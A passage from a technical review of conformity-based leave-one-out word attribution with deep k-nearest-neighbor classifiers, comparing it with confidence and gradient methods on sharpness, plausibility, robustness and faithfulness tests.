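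|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 of 15 | 1.000 | – | – |
| the | 15 of 15 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.02 |
| film | 15 of 15 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.05 |
| is | 15 of 15 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.02 |
| truly | 14 of 15 | 0.933 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| charming | 3 of 15 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.40 |

Both methods rank "charming" first and "truly" second. Confidence gives each of the remaining words a positive score, while conformity gives "the", "film" and "is" exactly zero.

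The zeros arise because conformity counts labels. Deleting "film" shifts the representation a little at each layer, and confidence shifts with it because it varies continuously. Conformity changes only if the number of positive neighbors changes. Even if the deletion replaced all 15 neighbors with different training examples, the score would still be zero as long as the new ones were positive too. A zero therefore does not show that the word had no effect on the representation. In a region where positive and negative examples mix, an equally small shift could replace several positive neighbors with negative ones, and the word would get a high score.

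The example also shows how much the scores depend on the missing pooling formula. If conformity were the lowest share among the layers, removing "truly" would lower one layer from 5 out of 5 votes to 4 out of 5, so "truly" would score 0.2. "Charming" would score 0.8 if the three votes left after its removal were spread evenly over the layers, and 1 otherwise. Its score would then be four or five times that of "truly", compared with twelve times under the pooled share.

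### Whether neighbors handle unfamiliar inputs better

Shortened sentences are often odd, so Wallace and colleagues need a score that behaves sensibly on inputs unlike the training data. They argue that conformity does, and rely on Papernot and McDaniel's experiments with images. Papernot and McDaniel trained one network to recognize handwritten digits and another to recognize house numbers in street photographs, then tested them on images of a different kind or on the usual test images rotated by 45 degrees.

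| Network | Unfamiliar images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The introduction to their paper summarizes these results as a credibility below 10 percent, compared with 20 to 50 percent for the softmax. The below-10-percent figure is true only of the handwritten digits. But credibility was lower than the softmax score in all four cases, and a low score is right for a letter that the network has to classify as a digit.

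Comparing the columns directly exaggerates the difference, however, because the two scores also differ on ordinary images. Softmax confidence was almost always above 0.8 on the normal test images, so it also fell a long way on unfamiliar ones. Credibility starts lower: Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), who rebuilt the digit classifier for *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, measured a mean of 0.66 on normal test images. A drop from 0.66 to 0.06 or 0.09 is still large in relative terms, and probably larger than the softmax's. But a fair test would measure how well each score separates familiar from unfamiliar images, which can't be worked out from two averages.

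Papernot and McDaniel also measured a different quantity from the one Wallace and colleagues use. The table reports credibility, which is a p-value, while conformity is a raw share of votes. The earlier case with ten calibration examples showed that an input can have a credibility of 0.3 and a conformity of 0.8. If nearly all calibration images have unanimous neighbors, an image with 90 percent agreement will have a credibility close to zero. The image results therefore support the claim that unfamiliar inputs have lower conformity than ordinary ones, but not that their conformity is low in absolute terms.

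Like the softmax, a vote share can be high even when an input is far from all the training examples. Every input has 75 nearest neighbors at each layer, however distant they are. If a strange sentence is far from the training data and its nearest neighbors all happen to be positive, its conformity is 1.

### Attacks on DkNN

Wallace and colleagues' second reason to trust conformity is that it resists adversarial examples, since it is difficult to find a change to an input that alters its neighbors at every layer. The first experiments gave some support for this. Papernot and McDaniel attacked the digit network with three standard methods. The softmax then classified between 0.7 and 27.1 percent of the altered images correctly, while DkNN, using the same network, classified between 16.8 and 94.4 percent correctly. Most of DkNN's mistakes had low credibility.

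Those attacks targeted the softmax, but an attacker who knows about DkNN can target the neighbors directly. Papernot and McDaniel tried this by pushing an image's first-layer representation towards that of an image from another class. This worked on 19.6 percent of the handwritten digits and 70 percent of the house numbers. They argued that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people as well, so the change in prediction was partly justified.

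Sitawarin and Wagner built a stronger attack. A vote among neighbors gives no gradient to follow, because a training example either is among the k nearest or isn't, and a slight change to the image usually doesn't affect which ones are. They replaced this hard cutoff with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so that an example near the cutoff counts partially. Gradient descent can then search for a change that brings the image closer to examples of a wrong class at all layers at once.

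On handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most a fifth of its range cut DkNN's accuracy from 98.83 to 17.44 percent, and changes of up to three tenths cut it to zero. The earlier first-layer attack left accuracy at 88.91 percent under the one-fifth limit.

Papernot and Frosst replied that fooling DkNN also requires high credibility in the wrong class, and that most of these altered images had little. This is fair for the attack that reached 17.44 percent, whose successful images had a mean credibility of only 0.10. But rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 would have lowered accuracy on normal digits to 91.15 percent, and 28 percent of the altered images would still have passed. Another version of the attack, which limited the total change to the image instead of the change per pixel, lowered accuracy to 0.6 percent with a mean credibility of 0.38. Sitawarin and Wagner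 had not tried to maximize credibility in their attacks. They nevertheless agreed that credibility detects adversarial examples better than the softmax does.

The attack refutes any strong claim that neighbors at every layer are hard to change, but it is little evidence about word deletion. An attacker searches an enormous number of possible changes for one that does damage, whereas leave-one-out makes one fixed change per word, which isn't chosen to fool the model.

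Resisting change is also only half of what a score must do to measure importance. It should stay the same when "the" is removed and fall when "charming" is removed. A score that never changed would be perfectly robust but would show no word as important. Testing the premise properly would require collecting shortened sentences, establishing which of them still support the original label, and checking whether conformity or confidence distinguishes them better. Neither the image experiments nor the attacks do this, and Wallace and colleagues left the question of whether DkNN's robustness extends to interpretations to future work.

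### Neighbor labels in modern text classifiers

Hashimoto and colleagues provide evidence from text, though again from whole inputs. They adjusted the softmax confidence of DeBERTaV3, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, using how close the 32 nearest training examples are in the last layer and what share of them carry the predicted label. That share is the conformity of a single layer. They combined both quantities into a factor that multiplies all the class scores. The factor works like a temperature that varies with the input, so it never changes the predicted class.

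The average gap between confidence and accuracy on movie reviews fell from 4.42 points to 0.95. On restaurant reviews, which the same classifier had not trained on, it fell from 4.69 to 1.45. Using distances without labels gave gaps of 1.33 on movie reviews and 2.23 on restaurant reviews. On natural language inference, adding the labels reduced the gap from 2.12 to 1.80 on SNLI, which the classifier had not trained on, but raised it from 1.28 to 1.41 on the dataset it had trained on. Most of the improvement in these averages therefore comes from distance, which conformity does not use.

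On the restaurant reviews, adding the neighbors' labels lowered the mean confidence of wrong predictions from 0.82 to 0.72, and that of correct ones only from 0.95 to 0.93. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that the labels contain information that the softmax misses. It does not show that a vote share without the softmax is a better score, or that it reacts correctly when one word is missing.

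### Time, memory and transformers

Conformity leave-one-out takes a lot of computation because it repeats the neighbor search for every word. A 20-word sentence from SST requires 21 runs of the BiLSTM, each followed by a search at five layers, for a total of 105 searches among 6,920 stored sentences. The confidence version requires the same 21 runs but no searches.

Storage grows with the number of training examples, the number of layers and their width. If each of the BiLSTM's five vectors held 300 four-byte numbers, the vectors for all of SST's training sentences would take up about 42 megabytes. RoBERTa's standard version has 12 layers with 768 numbers per token. Storing one token's vector from each layer for every pair in SNLI would take about 21 gigabytes, not counting any index to speed up the search.

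Searching one layer appears to add little time on modern hardware, judging by timings from Hashimoto and colleagues. On a natural language inference test set, the plain softmax took 8.4 seconds and their last-layer method took 9.1. An older method that averages neighbor distances at every layer took 785 seconds. Twelve searches at 0.7 seconds each would add only about 8 seconds, so the number of layers can't explain all of the difference, and much of it probably comes from the implementation. Leave-one-out would multiply any of these times by roughly the number of words in the input.

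Vellore and Jha also cite DkNN's demands on time and memory, and their method for BERT and RoBERTa, CONFIDE, uses a single layer. By default, it represents a text by the vector of a special token at the start of the text. They choose the layer by experiment, and early and middle layers often gave better-calibrated results than the last. Hashimoto and colleagues used only the last layer, and Wallace and colleagues used only the final two layers of their SNLI classifier, so both groups may have missed more useful layers.

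CONFIDE also replaces the vote with a ratio of distances:

nonconformity of x with y = (average distance to the k nearest examples of class y) / (average distance to the k nearest examples of other classes)

A small ratio means x lies much closer to class y than to the alternatives. Both this method and Hashimoto and colleagues' use neighbors to judge whole predictions. Published tests of conformity leave-one-out on transformers are hard to find. One could combine CONFIDE's ratio with word deletion, which would need only one search per class for each shortened sentence. But the ratio varies continuously, so deleting "film" from the example above would almost certainly change it slightly, and the exact zeros would disappear.

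## Whether conformity maps are sharper, and why

The exact zeros matter because the main advantage claimed for conformity leave-one-out is that its maps highlight fewer words. Wallace and colleagues found this on movie reviews and took it as a sign that conformity better identifies the important words. But a vote that doesn't respond to small changes will leave more words uncolored, whether or not those words are important.

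### Sharpness and plausibility

An attribution is sharp if a few words have most of the total score, and plausible if those are the words that people consider important. For example, a map that highlights only "the" is sharp but implausible. Sharpness can be calculated from the scores alone, but assessing plausibility requires human judgment.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility a little more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people. They separate it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and complain that many papers don't say which of the two they are evaluating. Their broader definition suggests a risk with sharp maps, which may convince readers simply by being tidy.

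Definitions of sparseness, the usual technical term for sharpness, often include a judgment about relevance. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, ask that irrelevant or weakly relevant features get negligible scores, which nobody can check without knowing which features are irrelevant. What they measure is the Gini index, which captures only concentration. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) gives it in this form:

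G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (a₍ₖ₎ / Σ a) × (n − k + 0.5) / n

Here n is the number of features and a₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest absolute score. G is 0 if all absolute scores are equal and 1 − 1/n if only one feature has a nonzero score. For the invented sentence "the film is truly charming", the maximum G is 0.8. G is 0.77 for the conformity scores and 0.57 for the confidence scores, so the conformity map is sharper.

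### The count on movie reviews

Wallace and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of words whose share of the sentence's total score was above 0.05, the level of a light blue or light red highlight. Sentences in the SST test set average 20.23 words.

| Method | Words highlighted | Share of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity leave-one-out | 3.65 | 18% |
| Gradient | 5.32 | 26% |
| Confidence leave-one-out | 5.79 | 29% |

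So conformity highlights about two fewer words than confidence in an average sentence. The difference is visible on the page, but the count is a rough measure of sharpness because it depends on a fixed threshold. If every word had the same score, a 19-word sentence would be fully highlighted and a 21-word sentence would have no highlights, although both maps would be equally flat. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) make the same objection to fixed thresholds in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, because scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer.

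Short sentences have the opposite problem. In "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful", one of the three published examples, an equal share is 0.2, so even a weak response gets some color. Wallace and colleagues say that both baselines highlight almost half the words in all three examples, many of them irrelevant. They judged irrelevance by eye. The wrongly highlighted words they name are "fiction" and "clash" in the preprint and "about" and "movie" in the workshop version, but "movie" appears in none of the three sentences.

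Wallace and colleagues divide each word's score by the total but don't say whether negative scores count as negative in that total. Suppose one word scores +0.40, another −0.30, and two unimportant words +0.01 each. If the total ignores signs, it is 0.72, and each unimportant word gets a share of 0.014. If positive and negative scores cancel, the total is only 0.12, and each unimportant word gets 0.083, enough for a highlight. Cancellation would therefore add highlights to the maps of any method that gives many words small nonzero scores, but it would not affect words that score exactly zero.

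### Votes move in steps

Conformity moves only in whole votes, each worth 1/375 for the BiLSTM if all layers are pooled, and stays flat in between. The invented example shows what this does to a map. Dividing its drops by their totals (0.867 for conformity and 0.59 for confidence) gives these shares:

| Deleted word | Conformity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.034 |
| film | 0 | 0.085 |
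| is | 0 | 0.034 |
| truly | 0.077 | 0.169 |
| charming | 0.923 | 0.678 |

Two words score above 0.05 by conformity and three by confidence. The extra word is "film", which looks like the kind of error that Wallace and colleagues describe. But both methods give the same two words the highest scores. Conformity highlights fewer words here because it rounds a small effect down to zero.

Rounding in this way can be defended because the neighbors' labels provide a cutoff that depends on the training data, whereas a cutoff at 0.05 is arbitrary. If the shortened sentence still lies among positive reviews at every layer, one can reasonably say that the deleted word changed nothing the network had learned to use in classifying. Wallace and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they call conformity robust to irrelevant changes.

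However, the vote can also ignore relevant changes. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of ordinary nearest-neighbor classifiers on eleven tabular and medical-image datasets. One method, occlusion, replaces one feature at a time with its average value and measures the change in output, much as leave-one-out does with words. To score an explanation, the researchers removed features from most to least important and recorded how soon the predicted class flipped. The score runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better.

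On chest X-rays, occlusion scored 0.880, meaning that removing the features it rated important rarely changed the prediction early on. Bley and colleagues' own method scored 0.189. It replaces the vote with a continuous function that has the same decision boundary, so a feature can get credit for moving the input towards the boundary even if no vote changes. It did better than occlusion on all eleven datasets, though on some the margin was small. Bley and colleagues think occlusion did badly because changing one feature usually can't change a discrete output.

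This should affect conformity less. Their classifiers had between 3 and 25 neighbors, compared with 375 for the BiLSTM, and a vote share can fall long before the majority changes. Still, the flat regions that make a conformity map short are the same kind that made occlusion uninformative in their tests.

### When a review says the same thing four times

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes gives no word significant importance. Their example is a positive review that expresses its sentiment in four ways. Deleting one expression leaves the other three, so the neighbors remain positive and conformity does not change.

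Normalization makes the map least reliable when the network's neighbors are most nearly unanimous. If all 375 neighbors are positive and remain so after any one word is deleted, every word scores zero, and normalizing means dividing by a total of zero, which is undefined. If one deletion loses a single vote and the others change nothing, that word gets a share of 1 and the darkest blue because of one training example out of 375. In general, losing one vote is enough to highlight a word whenever the deletions together lose fewer than 20 votes and none gains any.

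If a sentence with no highlights counts as zero, blank maps also lower the average of 3.65. If one map in ten were blank, the others would average 4.06 highlighted words. If 37 percent were blank, the others would average 5.79, the same as the figure for confidence. The true share is probably much lower, but Wallace and colleagues don't report it.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes the same weakness in general terms. If two inputs play an identical role and only one is necessary, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, gives them equal positive scores. A word's Shapley value is the change in the output when that word is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the sentence's words one at a time.

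In the review with four expressions of praise, suppose that each expression is treated as a unit and that conformity is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Whatever order they are added in, the first expression causes the whole change and the other three cause none. Each comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 0.25, while leave-one-out gives all four zero. Computing exact scores for a 20-word sentence would require a separate neighbor search for each of its 2²⁰ subsets of words, just over a million. In practice, one would estimate the scores by sampling a limited number of orders.

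Redundancy also hurts confidence leave-one-out, because the remaining praise keeps confidence close to 1. But confidence almost always changes a little, and dividing by the total makes even tiny changes show up in full color. This may be enough to highlight all four expressions, but it may also highlight a few irrelevant words.

### The claim about precision and recall

Wallace and colleagues say their method has "significantly higher precision, but slightly lower recall" than confidence-based methods. Here precision would be the share of highlighted words that people consider important, and recall the share of important words that the map highlights. Measuring either requires a list of the important words, which they did not have, so the claim describes their impression of the maps.

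Conformity maps may well be sharper, but a map that highlights fewer words would usually give that impression anyway. Suppose people mark four words in a sentence as important, and a method ranks those words first, second, third and fifth. Highlighting its top six words gives a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. With the same ranking, highlighting only the top three gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75.

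The higher recall of confidence calls for similar caution. Wallace and colleagues attribute it to confidence responding to every change in the input. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the prediction. Most methods highlighted both patches, as they should, but some may have done so only because they highlight everything, including patches that have no effect. Similarly, a map that colors nearly a third of a sentence will find some of the right words by chance.

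SST includes human ratings of single words, but these would be a poor ground truth for word importance. The raters saw the words outside their sentences, so "terribly" would count as negative even where it means "very". Wallace and colleagues argue that confidence-based methods make the same mistake, and they tested this separately.

### "Terribly" in front of praise

Wallace and colleagues give the example "Schweiger is talented and terribly charismatic", where both baselines give "terribly" a negative score. To see whether this was a general pattern, they found positive reviews in the development set that contain "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. This produced 66 examples. They ranked the words in each from most negative (rank 1) to most positive.

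| Method | Average rank of "terribly" |
|---|---|
| Conformity leave-one-out | 7.9 |
| Confidence leave-one-out | 1.68 |
| Gradient | 1.1 |

The two low averages are hard to dispute because confidence and gradient scores rarely tie. Both scores therefore ranked "terribly" as the most negative word, or nearly so, in almost every example. Most readers would find that implausible, but it could still be faithful to the network if the network treats the word as negative wherever it appears.

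The average rank of 7.9 is much less clear, because conformity scores often tie at zero. If all neighbors of the full sentence are positive, conformity is already 1 and no deletion can raise it, so no word can have a negative score. At worst, "terribly" ties for last place with every other word whose deletion changed no votes. If the ranking breaks ties at random, a word in a tie of m words at the bottom has an average rank of (m + 1)/2, so we would expect an average of 7.9 from a tie of about 15 words.

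A tie of that size is quite possible. If the 66 examples are about as long as other SST sentences, they have around 21 words each, including the added one. Three or four of those are highlighted, and many of the remaining 17 or so could score exactly zero. Ties alone could produce the whole 7.9. If the software kept tied words in sentence order, the rank would partly reflect where "terribly" stood in the sentence. The 7.9 would mean that about seven other words scored strictly lower only if all tied words received the smallest rank in the tie, which is 1 for a tie at the bottom. Wallace and colleagues don't state the rule they used.

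They say the baselines ignore the word's meaning in context, which suggests that conformity takes that meaning into account. But "terribly" strengthens the praise in these sentences, so a method that captured its meaning would give it a clearly positive score and a rank near the top, perhaps 19 or 20 out of 21. A rank of 7.9 fits better with a method that gives the word no weight. Giving it no weight is still more plausible than coloring it red, but one would expect that improvement from flat regions.

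An easy way to strengthen the test would be to report how often "terribly" scored below zero, exactly zero and above zero. It would also help to know how many different reviews the 66 examples come from. If each review appeared with all three replacements, there were only 22.

### Cutting the other maps to the same length

Showing that conformity chooses better words would require comparing maps with the same number of highlighted words. For each sentence, the confidence and gradient maps would be cut to as many top-ranked words as conformity highlights, and people would judge which selection is better. In the invented example, conformity highlights "charming" and "truly", which are also the top two words by confidence, so the difference between those two maps disappears. Wallace and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

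The results of Kamp and colleagues suggest that the way words are selected from a map can determine which method looks best. They compared six attribution methods with human highlights for natural language inference, using DistilBERT, a small transformer. When the number of words was fixed, gradient times input, which Wallace and colleagues used as their gradient baseline, was among the methods that agreed least with the others. Kamp and colleagues then let the number vary by keeping only words that scored above both their neighbors and the sentence average. Gradient times input and integrated gradients improved most, and the advantage of the other methods disappeared.

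In their data, people highlighted about 4 of 21 words on average, close to conformity's 3.65 of 20.23. This similarity is at best weak support for conformity, because the people were explaining a different task, the standard deviation was 3 words, and two selections of the same size can have no words in common.

It is also easy to make a map sharper without changing the ranking of its words. In the earlier temperature example, the weaker of the two words had a share of 5.5 percent, just enough for a highlight. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut that share to 0.3 percent and leave only one word highlighted. A useful second control would be to round changes in confidence to coarse steps and see whether the resulting maps highlight as few words as conformity maps do.

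Some later systems are explicitly designed to be sparse. *SPECTRA* (2021) describes classifiers that select a few words and base the prediction only on those. Some keep a fixed number of words, and others use sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. Because these systems are designed to select few words, a short list is not evidence that the list is right.

Confidence-based methods also differ in how diffuse they are. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) measured how much of the total importance belongs to the top-ranked words, which avoids setting a threshold on single scores. Integrated gradients was usually the sparsest method, apart from attention weights on some datasets, so it would have been a more demanding comparison than a single gradient. By the paper's criteria, a sparser method is preferable only if it is about as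 faithful as the others. This condition matters because a map can look sparse by wrongly hiding key features, as apparently happened in *GANMEX* (2020) with some image maps from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

### Whether readers are helped by shorter highlights

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* assumes that sparser maps are easier for people to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, using 100 movie reviews their model had classified correctly. They showed crowd workers only 10 to 50 percent of each review and asked whether the review was positive or negative. Some workers saw words the model had selected, and others saw the same amount of text chosen at random.

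When workers saw 10 percent of the text, they were right 61 percent of the time with the model's selection and 63 percent with the random one. The model's selection became more useful as it grew, and the gains leveled off at around 40 percent of the text. At that length, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random words.

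The experiment shows that a short selection can be too short to help. Its setting differs too much from saliency maps to conclude that confidence maps, which highlight 29 percent of a sentence, are better than conformity maps, which highlight 18 percent. A saliency map leaves the whole sentence visible, and its highlights are meant to explain the network's decision, not replace the text. The reviews in the experiment were also much longer than an SST sentence, where 10 percent is two words.

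Even readers who see the full text may not want the highlights. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts classified biomedical papers with the help of a model that highlighted words by attention weight. They generally didn't find the highlights helpful, though their ratings depended on how the weights were drawn. They preferred background color to bars that showed the weights more precisely. The study was small and covered only one kind of attribution, but the experts consistently found the model's predicted probability helpful.

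## Whether conformity maps are more faithful

People's reactions to highlights cannot show whether the network relied on the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's reasoning would already understand the network. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the network reached its predictions.

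Testing whether an explanation matches the network's reasoning requires a definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it relative to a particular model, a set of changes to the input and a tolerance. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance, and if training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way.

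Suppose the allowed changes are deletions of single words. The conformity score of "charming" is the fall in the neighbor vote after deleting "charming", so it predicts that fall perfectly. The confidence score predicts the fall in softmax probability just as perfectly. Each method therefore meets the first condition, but for a different classifier. Neither meets the second, because Wallace and colleagues trained their networks on whole sentences. Anyone claiming that one method is more faithful has to specify which classifier the map should explain, and then test the map on something other than the deletions that produced the scores.

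### Two classifiers in one network

Conformity leave-one-out explains the vote among neighbors, while confidence leave-one-out and the gradient explain the softmax output. The two classifiers have nearly equal accuracy, as Wallace and colleagues showed, but they may still make different predictions, or make the same predictions for different reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a measure for the first part, called fidelity. If an explanation can make predictions, its fidelity is how often it predicts the same label as the model. The neighbor vote makes predictions, so its fidelity to the softmax is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Wallace and colleagues don't report this share. When the two disagree, a conformity map either explains a label that the softmax did not predict or measures support for a label that lost the vote.

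The softmax and the nearest neighbors can give the same prediction for different reasons. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap between the class scores, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden vector. Moving that vector changes the gap only if it moves at least partly in the direction of the weights, but movement in any direction can change its distance to the training examples. The conformity score also counts neighbors in earlier layers. Deleting a word could therefore leave the softmax probability unchanged but move the sentence near a different group of training examples. A deletion could also lower the confidence while the sentence stays among neighbors with the same label.

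One reply is to deploy the neighbor classifier, so that a conformity map explains the system people use. Wallace and colleagues introduce DkNN in this way, as a change to how the network makes predictions at test time. This requires storing the training set's representations and searching them for every input. The map's faithfulness would still need testing. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a model just because its design is supposed to make it interpretable. Here only the final vote is easy to follow, because the BiLSTM's representations still determine which sentences count as close.

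The other reply is to keep the softmax and treat conformity as describing the representation that both classifiers share. Wallace and colleagues also suggest this, concluding that their maps give insight into the representations a model has learned. It fits the review by Sun and colleagues, who class neighbor-based interpretation as post-hoc, meaning applied after a network is trained. This reply is easier to adopt but supports a weaker claim. The map shows which words keep a sentence among training examples with a given label, but someone would still have to show that the softmax relies on the same words.

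The 2018 paper doesn't test faithfulness. Its evidence consists of example maps, counts of highlighted words and average ranks of selected words. Its abstract claims better alignment with human perception, which is a measure of plausibility. Wallace and colleagues explained that the field had no standard metrics, which was fair, although deletion tests already existed.

### Why deletion scores favor confidence

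The most common tests remove or keep the words that an attribution ranks highest and watch the model's output. They usually take two forms:

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without its top k words)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | the top k words alone)

If the top words matter, removing them should lower the confidence a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should lower it very little, so low sufficiency is good. Sufficiency can give odd results, though. In the "dancing" example from input reduction, a map that highlighted only "dancing" would get a sufficiency of 0.977 − 0.706 = 0.271, although the word agrees with the premise.

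*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies both formulas with k = 1. If t is the top-ranked word, comprehensiveness becomes

f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ₜ)

This is the confidence leave-one-out score of t. Confidence leave-one-out ranks the word with the highest score first, so no other method can beat it on any sentence. This result follows from the algebra and would hold even for an untrained network.

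For the same reason, no method can beat conformity leave-one-out if the test measures conformity instead of confidence. Suppose that in a negative review, deleting "dull" lowers confidence by 0.30 and conformity by 0.10, while deleting "lifeless" lowers confidence by 0.20 and conformity by 0.40.

| Method | Top word | Comprehensiveness by confidence | Comprehensiveness by conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
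| Confidence leave-one-out | dull | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Conformity leave-one-out | lifeless | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Sarpong and Commey point out a similar circularity in another test, which checks whether a method's scores add up to the change in the model's output. Methods designed to have this property pass the test trivially.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts label changes instead of drops in confidence for both scores, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a measure that checks whether the decision flips when the single most informative token is removed. Counting label changes seems more neutral, but with two classes, one deletion, and a decision made by the softmax, no other method can flip more labels than confidence leave-one-out. The label flips when the confidence falls below 0.5, and confidence leave-one-out ranks first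 the word whose deletion brings the confidence lowest, so if any single deletion flips the label, deleting that word does.

The guarantee no longer holds when more words are removed, because the two words with the largest separate effects may not have the largest joint effect. Removing more words also creates a problem for conformity, which highlights fewer than four words on average and may give many of the others exactly zero. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which tests explanations of language models with some attention layers removed, computes both scores for the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of tokens. In a 20-word sentence, the top 50 percent is ten words, so the choice of several of those ten would depend on how the software breaks ties.

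*Noiser* (2025) criticizes deletion scores for treating all the top words alike, and uses softer versions that mask parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance. These use the whole map, but the amount of masking then depends on how the scores are spread over the words, so a comparison between conformity and confidence would reflect that spread as well as faithfulness.

A fairer report would give each deletion score using both confidence and conformity, as in the table above. A method's win on its own measure would be weak evidence that it is more faithful. The evidence for conformity would be stronger if removing the top three words ranked by conformity lowered the softmax confidence more than removing the top three ranked by confidence.

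### Masking tests on text

No published comparison of this kind seems to include conformity, but several test its two rivals. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked 10 percent of the tokens, then 20 percent and so on up to 100, in order of importance, and measured how well the network still classified. The area under the resulting curve is small if performance falls early, so lower is better. They trained five networks of each type and averaged the results. For LSTMs, the recurrent type closest to the main network of 2018, they found:

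| Method | SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Occlusion | 54.73 | 45.01 | 48.68 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 49.52 | 43.57 | 48.71 |
| Gradient length | 38.26 | 36.22 | 37.23 |

Occlusion is close to confidence leave-one-out, except that it replaces the word with zeros instead of deleting it. On SNLI it hardly beat a random order. Gradient times input averages the elementwise products of the gradient and the embedding. That average is their dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks words the same way as the gradient baseline of Wallace and colleagues. It did little better than occlusion on SNLI and about the same on tweets. The length of the gradient vector, which clearly did best in the table, was not one of the 2018 baselines.

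Both baselines may therefore have been weak, which would make it easier for conformity to improve on them and less significant if it did.

Three years later, the order was reversed. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) first trained RoBERTa to handle missing words by masking a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leaving the other half intact. This did not hurt ordinary performance. They then masked the top tokens step by step, recomputing the importance scores after each step, and compared the fall in performance with that from random masking. The table shows the results for SST, where 0 means no better than random and 100 means that performance immediately fell to its level with every token masked.

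| Method | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 171.3 | 54.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 |
| Gradient times input | −12.2 | 23.5 |
| Gradient length | – | 40.4 |

A signed method can exceed 100 because it removes the words that support the correct label and keeps those that oppose it, which pushes the network towards the wrong answer. This effect accounts for most of leave-one-out's lead. Without signs, leave-one-out scored 54.9 against 40.4 for gradient length, and both scored 96.3 on a synthetic question-answering task.

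The test also favored leave-one-out, because leave-one-out here scores a word by masking it, and the test masks words too. Only a beam search did better on SST, scoring 187.3. It searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance most.

Leave-one-out did much better here than occlusion had in 2020. Three differences may explain this. Madsen and colleagues had trained their network to handle masks, recomputed the scores at each step and used a different architecture. They expected the mask training to help methods that mask words, but they could not isolate its effect. They regard the test as invalid on a network without such training, so they did not run it on one.

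For the 2018 networks, which had no such training, the earlier study is the closer comparison. Wallace and colleagues argue that conformity helps because it works better than confidence on sentences unlike the training data. Mask training would also help test this explanation. If it is right, any advantage in faithfulness should shrink once the network has learned to handle missing words.

Both studies explain the correct label instead of the predicted one, and judge performance against the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels, because an explanation should work as well for wrong predictions as for right ones. When the network makes a mistake, a person wants to know why it predicted the wrong label, and neither study quite measures how well a method explains that.

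### Retraining without the top words

Another test retrains the network after each round of masking, so that it has seen masked text during training. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, each round masks another 10 percent of the tokens, trains a new network on the masked data and recomputes the importance scores. If performance falls faster than it does with random masking, the importance measure found words that mattered.

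Recomputing the scores is necessary because words can be redundant. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "liked", and a method correctly ranks "great" first. After "great" is masked, the retrained network can do just as well using "liked". When the method scores the masked review again, it should rank "liked" first, and the next round will remove it.

This test is fairer to conformity than the deletion scores are, because it measures a new network's performance rather than the quantity either method uses to score words. Whether the new network used the softmax or the neighbor vote would also matter little if their accuracies stayed as close as they were in 2018.

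But the new network isn't the one being explained. If performance falls, the masked words carried information about the label that the architecture can learn, but the original network may not have used them. Masking can also reveal the label. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, where it might appear in "not bad", the new network can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Performance then goes up, and the method looks less faithful than it is.

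The study covers attention weights and three gradient methods, but not leave-one-out. The gradient methods use lengths or absolute values. The results for an LSTM with attention depend heavily on the task. They are on the same scale as the previous table.

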